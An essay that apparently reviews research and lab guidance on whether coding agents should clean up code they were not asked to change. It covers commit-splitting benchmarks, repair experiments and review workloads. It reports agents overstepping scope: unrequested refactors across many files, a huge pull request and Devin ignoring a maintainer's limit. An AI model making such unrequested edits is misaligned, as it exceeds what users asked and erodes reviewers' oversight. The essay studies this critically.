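Only two of the four agents matched the developers' commits better than the simple rule did, but the best agent confined test failures to one commit almost exactly as often as the developers did. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 also agreed more with each other (0.59) than with the developers, so part of the mismatch may reflect the developers' personal habits rather than the agents' mistakes. Habits explain the results of the two weaker agents less well, because those agents scored lower on both measures.

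Agents often grouped unrelated hunks because they were in the same file. For example, they might put the "d2" rename in the same commit as the rounding fix. They also often put tests or supporting edits with whatever change was nearest, so a new test for the rounding fix might end up in the tax helper's commit.

The researchers then gave the agents automatic hints about which hunks depended on each other and which had different roles. The hints raised the match from 0.31 to 0.38 for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 0.29 to 0.34 for Kimi K2.5, but made no significant difference to the other two. Kimi K2.5 also made more basic errors, leaving out hunks or assigning them twice in 250 of the 800 cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in two.

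The results show how well agents tidy a finished change, with one prompt and one attempt per case. An agent that commits as it works also knows why it made each edit, but it may leave commits that record false starts.

### Do split histories help other agents?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether splitting a change into several commits helps another agent fix a bug in it. Their tool, RucTangle, first prompts an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash to propose an ordered list of commits. It applies them one at a time and checks that the code still loads, which catches mistakes like separating the two backend edits. If a check fails, RucTangle tries another order, then lets the agent revise the plan up to twice. As a last resort, it merges neighbouring commits until the code loads.

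RucTangle was run on 131 large patches that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and every resulting history was runnable after every commit. The tool's last step partly guarantees this, because it can put the whole patch in one commit, which always passes if the final code loads. RucTangle seldom had to do so. Half the histories had eight or more commits, and only one patch stayed in a single commit. Of the tests that passed at the end, 1.7% failed at some earlier commit, compared with 16% to 32% for four other methods.

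For the repair experiment, Jiang and colleagues collected 453 patches that broke previously passing tests. The patches came from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max. These models are much newer than those Tian and colleagues studied, but the sample includes only patches that broke tests, so it can't show how often newer models add unrequested cleanup.

Other models then tried to repair the code, either without the patch's history or with RucTangle's commits and the one `git bisect` identified as the likely cause. A repair succeeded only if it fixed all the broken tests and broke no others. The first two models in the table made three attempts at each of the 453 patches, and the others made one attempt at each of 150.

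| Repairing model | Success without history | Success with split history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The results for the last four models are based on few repairs. Qwen3.7-Flash gained five successes and GPT-6-Luna lost two, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The results for the first two models are better evidence, and both models improved by about five percentage points.

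All six models fixed the original failures more often when they had the history, but five of them also broke other tests more often. With the history, GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but introduced new failures in 43.3%, up from 34.0%. The history seems to have helped it find the fault but not avoid breaking other parts of the program.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the patch and how much from `git bisect`. The first two models also received histories from two other splitting tools, without a bisect result, and improved by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. When Jiang and colleagues merged RucTangle's commits to halve the number in each history, Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. This suggests that smaller commits help, but merging also made the bisect result less precise, because the commit it identified contained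 more edits.

Commit messages could help or mislead repair agents. In one patch, an agent had added a call that marked a piece of data as processed but also erased it before the program had read it. A repair agent without the commit history removed the call, which fixed one test and broke three others. An agent with the history read in the commit message why the call was there, kept it, and moved it to after the program had read the data.

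In another patch, an agent had mistakenly deleted code that added line breaks to a help text. RucTangle's agent called the line breaks "redundant" in its message for this commit. One repair agent found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but it kept returning to the message and asking whether the tests were wrong instead. It ran out of steps without changing anything. In a second attempt, the same model had similar doubts but restored the code, and all the tests passed.

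## What laboratories and projects tell coding agents

A coding agent reads more than the user's request before it starts work. The company behind the product supplies a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that comes ahead of the user's message. A project can add its own rules in a file in the repository, often called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Any of these can include a rule about unrequested cleanup, and the possible rules are of four kinds:

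- Do only what the user asked.
- Report other problems but don't fix them.
- Clean up in a separate commit.
- Clean up as you go.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish sample instructions that developers can copy into their own agents. The advice on cleanup mostly limits the agent to what the user requested, and some versions also have it report what else it noticed.

### Do only what the user asked

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Its sample instruction allows only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary, and adds that "a bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up". The instruction also tells the agent not to add comments to code it didn't change or write a helper function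 for something that happens only once.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* contains a similar instruction for a later model and links the problem to effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. At higher effort, Fable 5 can gather more context and deliberate more than routine work needs, and Anthropic offers the instruction to prevent unrequested tidying or refactoring then. The same model could therefore return a longer diff for the billing bug just because someone had raised the setting.

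OpenAI gives similar instructions. One developer message for its models, which other sites have copied, tells a coding agent to ignore unrelated bugs and broken tests because fixing them isn't its responsibility. The agent should also keep its changes minimal and match the existing style, but fix problems at the root cause where possible. That last instruction can widen a change. If the rounding bug were in the tax helper, an agent could argue that having five copies is part of the root cause.

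### Report but do not fix

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model may go beyond a request for an open-ended feature by fixing nearby code, extending behaviour the task didn't mention or committing too many test files. Anthropic suggests instructing it to treat any cleanup the task didn't call for as "a suggestion to make at the end, not a change to make". If the model finds existing bugs or slow code while working, Anthropic suggests telling it to leave them alone and list them in its summary, unless the requested behaviour can't work without the repair.

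This exception is narrower than Fowler's preparatory refactoring, which only has to make the requested change easier. Suppose again that the rounding bug were in the tax helper. The agent could correct all five copies without merging them, so it could only suggest the merge. It's less clear whether the agent may correct all five. A request to fix the tax on invoices might cover only the copy in the billing file, in which case the agent should report the other four.

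Under the same instruction, the agent can check its work however it likes, but it should commit tests only if the task asks for them or the repository already keeps tests for that kind of change. Anthropic suggests roughly one focused test for each stated behaviour. For the billing fix, that could be the test with three charges of 0.4 cents.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says the model can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. If the agent sees a better approach, Anthropic wants it to mention it in a sentence and continue with the task as the user set it.

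Reporting at the end also suits an agent that works alone. For long unattended tasks, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5.1 that the user isn't watching and that a mid-task question will block the work. The agent should go ahead with reversible steps that follow from the request, and stop for genuine changes of scope. Renaming "d2" is reversible but doesn't follow from "fix the rounding bug", so the agent finishes the fix and then mentions the name in its report.

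Under these instructions, the agent sometimes shouldn't change any code. If the manager types "some invoices come out a cent short" without requesting a change, then under Anthropic's wording for both Fable models, the agent should report its findings and stop until she asks for a fix.

Individual developers have written similar rules. In *How to stop Claude from doing more than you asked*, Zac describes asking for a bug fix and getting a diff across five files that also refactored a function, added a helper and a utility for later, and rewrote comments. Under his rule, the agent changes as little as possible and notes possible improvements separately.

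### Clean up in a separate commit

Anthropic's instruction to Fable 5.1 about existing bugs forbids fixing them "in this change", which leaves room for a fix in another commit, but its instruction about cleanup forbids making the change at all. A team that wants cleanup in a separate commit therefore needs to write that rule itself, and could adapt MetalK8s's rule for human contributors or Beck's division between structure and behaviour.

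The team also needs to know which instruction takes precedence when two conflict. According to *System Prompt of Codex*, a third-party copy of instructions for OpenAI's agent, instructions in the prompt override AGENTS.md, and an AGENTS.md file deeper in the folder structure overrides one higher up. Suppose a company's main AGENTS.md encourages cleanup in separate commits, but the one in the billing folder forbids cleanup. An agent fixing the rounding bug would leave "d2" alone unless the user asked for the rename.

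An AGENTS.md file can also cause cleanup without mentioning it. Under the same instructions, the agent must run every automated check that AGENTS.md lists, even after a simple documentation edit, and do its best to make them pass. If one of the billing project's checks rejects files with inconsistent indentation, the three-line fix fails that check, and the agent has a reason to reindent 400 lines. The project could avoid this by checking only changed lines.

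Much of the laboratories' advice on commits is about not losing work. Anthropic describes Git as a log of what the agent has done, with checkpoints the agent can restore. For very long tasks, Anthropic also recommends telling the agent to commit significant work before it runs out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Commits made to save work may mix purposes or stop halfway through an edit, which is mainly a problem for teams that don't squash them.

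Other rules protect people's existing work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests requiring confirmation before the agent pushes code, rewrites published commits or deletes branches. OpenAI instructs Codex to ignore someone else's existing edits in unrelated files without reverting them, and to stop and ask if unexpected changes appear while it works. Without such a rule, an agent trying to produce a clean three-line diff might throw away a colleague's unfinished work.

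### Clean up as you go

Anthropic advises users to ask explicitly if they want Claude to do more than the task strictly requires. A team that wants its agent to follow the boy scout rule would therefore have to put it in CLAUDE.md, perhaps as "leave every file you edit a little cleaner than you found it". An agent could follow that instruction by renaming just one variable or by reindenting the whole file.

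The laboratories do ask agents to clean up after themselves. In a sample instruction, Anthropic tells Claude to delete any temporary scripts and helper files it created. Google likewise holds human authors to a stricter standard for problems they introduced than for problems they found.

Anthropic has also moved some decisions about style from fixed rules to the model's judgement. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 24 July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default. The new one asks for code that reads like the code around it, with similar naming and a similar number of comments. This resembles the Git project's rule for contributors, and it does not permit the agent to change the surrounding code.

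The same article recommends using CLAUDE.md mainly for "gotchas", facts about a code base that an agent wouldn't work out from the files. The half-second delay is a good candidate. Once someone knows that the payment service needs it, they can warn the next agent with one line in CLAUDE.md or a comment beside the code.

### The billing example under each instruction

The table assumes that the agent follows each instruction exactly, and it leaves out the new test. The delay stays in the code in every row because nobody yet knows what it is for.

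| Instruction | Lines changed | Commits | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do only what the user asked | 3 | 1 | Stays as it is, and the agent need not mention it |
| Report but do not fix | 3 | 1 | The summary lists the name, the five helpers, the indentation and the delay |
| Clean up in a separate commit | Up to 449 | Up to 4 | The agent does the cleanup, one piece per commit, and should ask about the delay |
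| Clean up as you go | 9 to 449 | Probably 1 | Depends on when the agent stops |

The instructions in the first two rows produce identical diffs, so a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell which one the agent had. Only the summary differs, and the team won't keep its list unless someone copies it into the pull request or an issue.

The third row also depends on how the agent opens pull requests. Copilot cloud agent can open only one per task, so a team that squashes would lose the separation again.

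### Do agents obey?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1. When the model is instructed to report existing problems and limit tests, unrequested additions and committed test code "drop substantially", while task success doesn't measurably change. Anthropic doesn't give figures, the number of tasks or a definition of an unrequested addition. It reports the result for open-ended features, where an agent has more room to add things than in a three-line fix. The instruction covers existing bugs, ambiguous requests and tests together, so the result doesn't show how much each part contributes.

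Anthropic also reports that cutting Claude Code's system prompt caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is weak evidence about cleanup, because an evaluation that only runs tests would give the 3-line diff and a correct 449-line diff the same score. Anthropic still recommends explicit limits on scope for Fable 5.1, which came out after the cut, so it evidently doesn't expect good judgement to be enough every time.

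OpenAI has shortened its instructions too. Its main principle for prompting GPT-5-Codex, a model for coding agents, was "less is more," and the model's developer message was about 40% as long as GPT-5's (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that instructions left over from older models can add noise or lead to overly mechanical answers. But it still tells developers to state which constraints matter, and these can include a limit on cleanup.

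Several things could weaken a rule that an agent has read:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and found system prompts, project rules and user requests that contradicted each other about comments and documentation. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so.
- **Long sessions.** In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic warns that performance degrades as the context fills up, so a rule from the start of a session might lose force. Its guide to Opus 5 claims that the model follows instructions consistently throughout its context. Both are the company's own descriptions, without published measurements.
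- **Obeying too literally.** If a code review prompt asks Opus 5 to report only severe problems, it may do exactly that and report less. An agent told to keep its summary short might similarly leave out the half-second delay.

Evidence from outside the laboratories is thinner. Zac says his prompt stops the extra edits, but that is one developer's experience. Devin did not leave a file alone when a maintainer told it to, but one case isn't enough to tell how often agents ignore explicit limits. Obedience probably varies by model, since Kimi K2.5 made far more basic errors than GPT-5.4 on the related task in *AtomicCommitBench*.

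A good way to test these instructions would be to give the same agent the same tasks with and without them. To find unrequested edits, researchers could undo each block of changed lines in turn and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, the block might be cleanup, but a person would have to check because tests are often incomplete.

The number of attempts researchers need depends on what they want to detect. Tian and colleagues found refactorings in about 21% of agents' patches. If an instruction halved that rate, researchers would need, by a standard calculation, about 190 independent attempts with the instruction and 190 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Enormous changes are harder to study because they are probably much rarer. If one attempt in 1,000 rewrote dozens of files, a group of 190 would have an 83% chance of containing none, and researchers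 would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Any such result would also soon be out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and lists approvals and code ownership among the areas where the model differs from earlier ones. It recommends that developers retest advice written for one model before using it with another.

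## Which norms coding agents should inherit

Most of the laboratories' instructions limit an agent to what the user asked for. Programmers never agreed on a rule that strict for themselves, but a stricter rule may make sense for agents because some of the reasons behind the human norms depend on who writes the code.

### Single-purpose commits

People divide their work into single-purpose commits so that others can review it, undo part of it or trace a fault in it. These reasons depend less on who wrote the code than on how much code is submitted, and agents have greatly increased that amount in at least one company.

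*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

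Tripling the number of commits adds fewer than two tests to a `git bisect` search. Understanding and reverting the commit it finds is harder. A developer who traces a fault to a colleague's commit can ask the colleague, but an agent's session has ended, so she has only the diff and the message. Commits also get harder to revert as merges speed up. Almost any later edit to the billing file would stop Git from automatically reverting the 449-line commit, while the three-line fix stays easy to revert until someone edits the lines around it.

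Splitting a tangled change into single-purpose commits is less work for an agent than for a person. *Getting Untangled* (Beck, 2022) describes a programmer who alternates between tidying and changing behaviour for an hour and ends up with a tangle. Shipping the tangle would be quick but impolite to reviewers and prone to errors, while separating it would take more work. An agent can do that work in minutes. Its groupings often differ from a developer's, but in *AtomicCommitBench* the best agent confined test failures to one commit as well as the developers had.

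An agent that committed each time it switched between structural and behavioural changes would avoid tangling them. Beck's *Augmented Coding* includes the prompt he used while an agent wrote a data-structure library. In it, he tells the agent to keep structural and behavioural changes in separate commits, to run the tests before and after every structural change, and to state in each commit message which kind of change it contains. One reader replied that AI often ignored his instructions to work in test-driven steps. He now switches phases himself with an editor extension, which records the current phase in a file that the agent reads before doing anything.

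Agents should follow the norm of single-purpose commits at least as strictly as people do, since they can rarely claim, as people sometimes can, that untangling a week's work would take days.

### If machines do the reviewing

One objection is that a tidy history matters less once nobody reads it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex agents produced roughly a million lines in about 1,500 pull requests. According to the summary in bra1ndump's *openai harness engineering*, agents review their own and each other's changes with hardly any human review, few checks can block a merge, and the team squashes each pull request into one commit.

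The objection is right about commits inside a branch that the team will squash, where polishing them helps nobody, but it doesn't apply to the commit that reaches the default branch. A team that lets changes in with few checks expects to correct some of them afterwards, and must then find and remove the bad ones. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers later reverted fell slightly, but the number of reverts per developer rose by about 40% because there were many more pull requests.

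During an outage, going back to a version that worked yesterday is safer than trusting a patch that nobody has run, even if an agent can write the patch in five minutes. For an ordinary bug, a quick new fix may make reverting unnecessary. *The AI-Ready Software Developer #7*, kelaenderkoe's copy of a post subtitled "Commit On Green, Revert On Red", applies reverting on a scale of minutes. It advises small steps with constant testing, so that throwing away a failed step loses little work.

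Programs can also use a history split into separate commits. In Jiang and colleagues' repair experiment, a split history and a bisect result modestly helped two of the models. An agent also normally starts a session with no memory of earlier ones, so the commit message is one of the few places where the reason for an edit survives.

### Who reads the extra lines

The boy scout rule is based on the assumption that a small cleanup takes little work. When an agent does the cleanup, the editing takes almost no work, and most of the effort falls to the reviewer.

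At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an automated reviewer covered 84%, up from about 19%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. The table applies these rounded percentages to a company that began with 100 pull requests and ten reviewers.

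| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89 | 211 |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Pull requests that no person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Each reviewer now has twice as many pull requests to deal with but comments on only 4.3, up from 3.9. Useful human attention seems to be nearly fixed. If an agent adds the merged tax helper to a rounding fix, the reviewer either takes time from another pull request or approves 40 lines she hasn't really read.

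It is less clear that this did any harm. Merge and revert rates stayed about level, which He and colleagues took as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that these rates miss many defects and don't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually keen adopter with unlimited AI budgets, and the study didn't measure how much cleanup the company's pull requests contained.

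Automated reviewers may not make up for the lack of human reading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people who review with AI assistance report more minor problems but no additional serious ones. It recommends that people keep the key decisions in a review and leave much of the rest to agents.

Some cleanup needs hardly any human attention. For example, a program could confirm that the 400 reindented lines change nothing but spacing. Review effort is therefore a weak argument against agents reindenting code, as long as they do it in a separate commit, but a good argument against them merging helpers or splitting functions unasked.

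That is also why agents should separate cleanup from changes in behaviour. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go in without a human review. Pull requests that only change structure, in Beck's sense, are obvious candidates, provided something other than the agent's own label confirms that the behaviour is the same. Otherwise a mislabelled change would skip the review that might have caught it.

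### Will cleanup happen later?

Fowler and Jeffries want programmers to clean up now because the time for it rarely comes later. Agents weaken this argument, since a team can send one to do the cleanup next week. OpenAI says its engineers use Codex for refactoring, migrations and code cleanup.

Lopopolo's team first spent every Friday, a fifth of its working time, removing what it called "AI slop" by hand, and couldn't keep up. According to gu-log's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), the team then wrote its principles into the repository and had Codex search for code that broke them and open refactoring pull requests. People spent less than a minute reviewing and merging each one. Another summary, *Harness Engineering*, reports that most of them merged automatically.

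These are second-hand accounts of one new project, at a company that sells the agent, and they don't measure whether the code improved. A minute is enough time to review a rename, but not to notice that one of five tax helpers treats refunds differently, unless the agent has recalculated last month's invoices and put the result in the pull request.

Still, a separate cleanup has advantages. An agent that searches the whole code base can find all five helpers, while one that is fixing the rounding may open only the billing file. The urgent fix also doesn't have to wait for the cleanup. But if a team tells its agents to leave everything else alone and never schedules a cleanup, Jeffries's warning applies as much as ever.

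### Unwritten reasons and other people's code

An agent can read every caller of a function and years of commit messages in a few minutes, which few people would do before deleting a line. It is therefore well placed to find a reason that someone recorded, but it cannot find one that a colleague only mentioned in conversation. A person who has worked on the billing system for three years may already know about the half-second delay, so Chesterton's rule restricts a newly started agent more often than it restricts her.

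There is a little evidence that agents do worse on the edits they weren't asked for. It comes from the verdicts of the two models that Tian and colleagues used to sort agents' refactorings:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Refactorings judged unnecessary | 46% | 58% |
| Share of the unnecessary ones judged unsafe | 75% | 70% |
| Share of the necessary ones judged unsafe | 40% | 16% |

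Both models judged the unnecessary refactorings to be riskier. Having called an edit unnecessary, they may have been too quick to call it unsafe as well. The patches also came from older models. If the pattern is real, one explanation is that an agent figures out the code its task involves and guesses about the rest.

The boy scout rule also assumes a team whose members share the code and will keep working with it. The agent is instead doing one task for one person, who has to answer for every line in the pull request and may have no say over the four other files that contain the tax helper.

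An agent can serve a developer's broader interests without making changes she didn't ask for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and rejects naive instruction-following. A developer who asks for a rounding fix presumably also wants code that she can maintain. The agent can suggest a rename in one sentence of its summary, and she can approve it in a few seconds. If the agent has already made the change, she has to read it before she can refuse it.

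The same document generally favours judgement over fixed rules, and reserves rules mainly for cases where mistakes are severe, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Renaming "d2" meets none of these conditions, while deleting the delay could meet the first two. The better reason for a fixed limit on scope is that it makes the agent predictable. A reviewer who approves half her pull requests without comment relies on one labelled "rounding fix" to contain only that fix.

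### The case for letting agents clean

Beck (2025) makes the most prominent argument that agents which never clean up code will ruin a project. In his talk *Kudzu to Garden*, he measures software by its features and its options, meaning the changes that programmers can still make to it. Each new feature uses up some options. An agent left alone keeps adding features until the project "goes solid" and nobody can change it. He kept restarting the same projects for this reason, and one of them reached a fourth version.

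Beck (2025), in *Sustainable Augmented Development*, attributes the problem to agents that "don't clean the kitchen as they cook". The newsletter summary of his April 2026 article on the subject describes agents' code as a poor copy of the mediocre code they trained on (Beck, in *Coding with Genies*).

Leaving a mess may also do more harm when agents work near it. According to gu-log, Codex copied outdated patterns from surrounding code and spread them through the project. An agent that finds five copies of the tax helper may assume they are the project's convention and write a sixth, while a person may just be annoyed. If a team merges 20 changes a week and one in 50 adds a copy, it will have about 20 more copies after a year, or about 60 if it merges three times as many changes.

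What the agent learned about the code is also lost when the session ends. To fix the rounding, it may have had to establish that "d2" is the due date, and the next agent and the next person will have to establish it again. Repeating the work takes an agent little effort, so Ward Cunningham's argument for writing an insight into the code at once is weaker for agents. It is as strong as ever for people, and someone who opens the billing file next year won't see a remark in a chat summary. The insight needs to go somewhere lasting, such as a comment or an issue.

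How much decay agents cause is uncertain. The blog post *staying out of the genie tarpit* cites figures from the analytics company GitClear, according to which refactoring fell from 25% of code changes in 2021 to under 10%. This fits Beck's account, but the fall began before coding agents existed. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests for maintenance, a category that includes cleanup, grew as fast as pull requests overall. They also found that AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Messy old code might be holding the agents back, though the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

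I would not base a rule on any of these figures alone, but Beck's argument doesn't need precise ones. It shows that somebody has to clean up regularly, but not that the cleanup belongs in a bug fix. In the talk, Beck cleans up between features, and in his account of the library he lists functionality he hadn't asked for as a sign that the agent was going off track, even when it was a reasonable next step.

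### Who argues for what

Both laboratories' sample instructions support strict scope, as do developers like Zac. Beck (2025) includes the same idea in *Persistent Prompting*, where he lists orders he was tired of repeating, such as to write only the code that a test requires. He writes that stopping an agent from doing bad things to his code often matters more than getting it to do good ones. Supporters of this position must believe that unwanted edits do more harm than missed cleanups.

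Reporting without fixing is Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.1, from 2026. It improves on strict scope only if someone acts on the report.

Beck's prompt is the clearest statement that cleanup should be separate from changes in behaviour. Beck tells the agent to "eliminate duplication ruthlessly" but to commit the result separately. Lopopolo's team went further in 2026 by having other agents do the cleanup at a different time. Both approaches create additional pull requests, so they need either reviewers with time to read them or checks good enough to replace the reviewers.

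Standing permission has surprisingly few advocates. The kelaenderkoe post comes close, because its author wants programmers to deal with every code smell the model produces before the model has to walk through "a minefield of its own creation". But this concerns code the model has just written, and he prefers to refactor with his editor's automatic tools because they are predictable. A full boy scout rule for agents would also cover old code that other people wrote, where the arguments about review, unwritten reasons and ownership are strongest.

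Beck appears under two headings because he wants the agent to stay strictly within scope while it works on a feature but allows more cleanup between features. The positions differ more on who decides when to clean up code than on whether code should be clean. Better automated review would strengthen the case for giving agents standing permission to clean up, and routine use of cleanup agents would strengthen the case for strict scope.

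### Hard cases

Even an agent under strict scope should make a structural change that nobody requested if the fix can't work without it. Suppose the function that rounds to a cent is private to another file, and the billing fix has to call it from a new place. The agent should then make the function accessible. Beck's usual advice for a hard change, repeated in *Tidy First Example* (Beck, 2025), is to make the change easy and then make the easy change. That advice is broader, because it also covers cleanup that merely helps. If the rounding bug were in the five tax helpers, merging them first would be better engineering than correcting each one. A good agent should propose the merge and wait for an answer, or put it in its own commit if the user isn't available and the project allows separate cleanup. In either case, the structural commit should come before the fix.

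**Code that the fix leaves unused.** Suppose the old billing code rounded each item with a function called "roundItem", and nothing calls it after the fix. The agent's own change left the function unused, so the agent should delete it in the same commit. Reverting the fix then restores the function too. To find such leftovers, the agent can list the unused code before and after its edit. It should delete only what is new on the second list and mention the rest in its report. If outside programs could call the function, the agent also has to search other repositories. Requests for deletion also need a limit, since the pull request with 16,881 changed lines began with three lines of dead code.

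**A checker that fails the whole file.** The billing project's style checker might reject the file for its mixed indentation, whatever the agent does to the rounding. An agent should run the checker before editing anything. If the file already fails and the failure doesn't block the merge, the agent can report this and leave the 400 lines alone. If the failure does block the merge, the fix requires the reindentation, so the agent should run the project's formatting tool, put the result in its own commit, and then commit the three lines. Beck's prompt leads to the same result, because it allows a commit only when every warning is resolved and requires structural changes to come first and separately. The agent shouldn't switch the checker off to keep the diff small, since that is a larger unrequested change than the reindentation. If the team squashes commits, a person should start a second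 task for the formatting and merge it first.

**A nearby security flaw.** While reading the billing file, the agent notices that the program builds a database command by pasting in whatever name the customer typed. An attacker could type a command instead of a name and read other customers' invoices. Fixing this changes the program's behaviour, so no cleanup norm permits it, and the Debian case shows the harm that a confident edit to security code can do. Saying nothing would be worse, so the agent shouldn't take OpenAI's instruction to ignore unrelated bugs to mean that it needn't mention them. It should report the flaw immediately, and separately from minor issues such as the variable name. In a public project it should report the flaw privately, because attackers could read a pull request description. It can offer a fix in a separate pull request, and it should not write new code that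 depends on the flawed command.

If a project's AGENTS.md includes the boy scout rule and tells every contributor to leave each file cleaner, its owners have accepted the extra review work, and the agent should comply. It should do the minimum, such as renaming "d2", in a separate commit that a reviewer can check at a glance. The owners should expect the review work to grow with output, because a team that merges three times as many pull requests will also have three times as many small cleanups to read. If the user has asked for only the fix, her request comes first, and the agent can mention that it skipped the project's rule.

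### The norms under each position

The table assumes that the agent reports anything dangerous under every position.

| Norm | Premise that decides it | Strict scope | Report only | Separate cleanup | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose commits | People or programs will later search, copy or undo the changes | Follow | Follow | Follow, with one commit per cleanup | Follow, though cleanup easily slips into the fix |
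| One concern per pull request | A reviewer accepts or rejects the whole | Follow | Follow | Follow, at the cost of more pull requests | Often broken |
| Cleanup apart from behaviour changes | The two need different checks | Applies only to cleanup the fix requires | Applies only to cleanup the fix requires | Follow always | Follow, or the reviewer must sort the lines |
| Preparatory refactoring | The fix needs it, or is only easier with it | Only if needed | Only if needed; otherwise suggest it | Yes, in an earlier commit | Yes |
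| Deleting newly unused code | The agent's own change made it unused | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the fix | Yes, and older unused code once someone can explain it |
| Boy scout rule | Reviewers have time now, and nobody will clean later | Drop | Keep the noticing, drop the editing | Keep, in another commit or another task | Keep |
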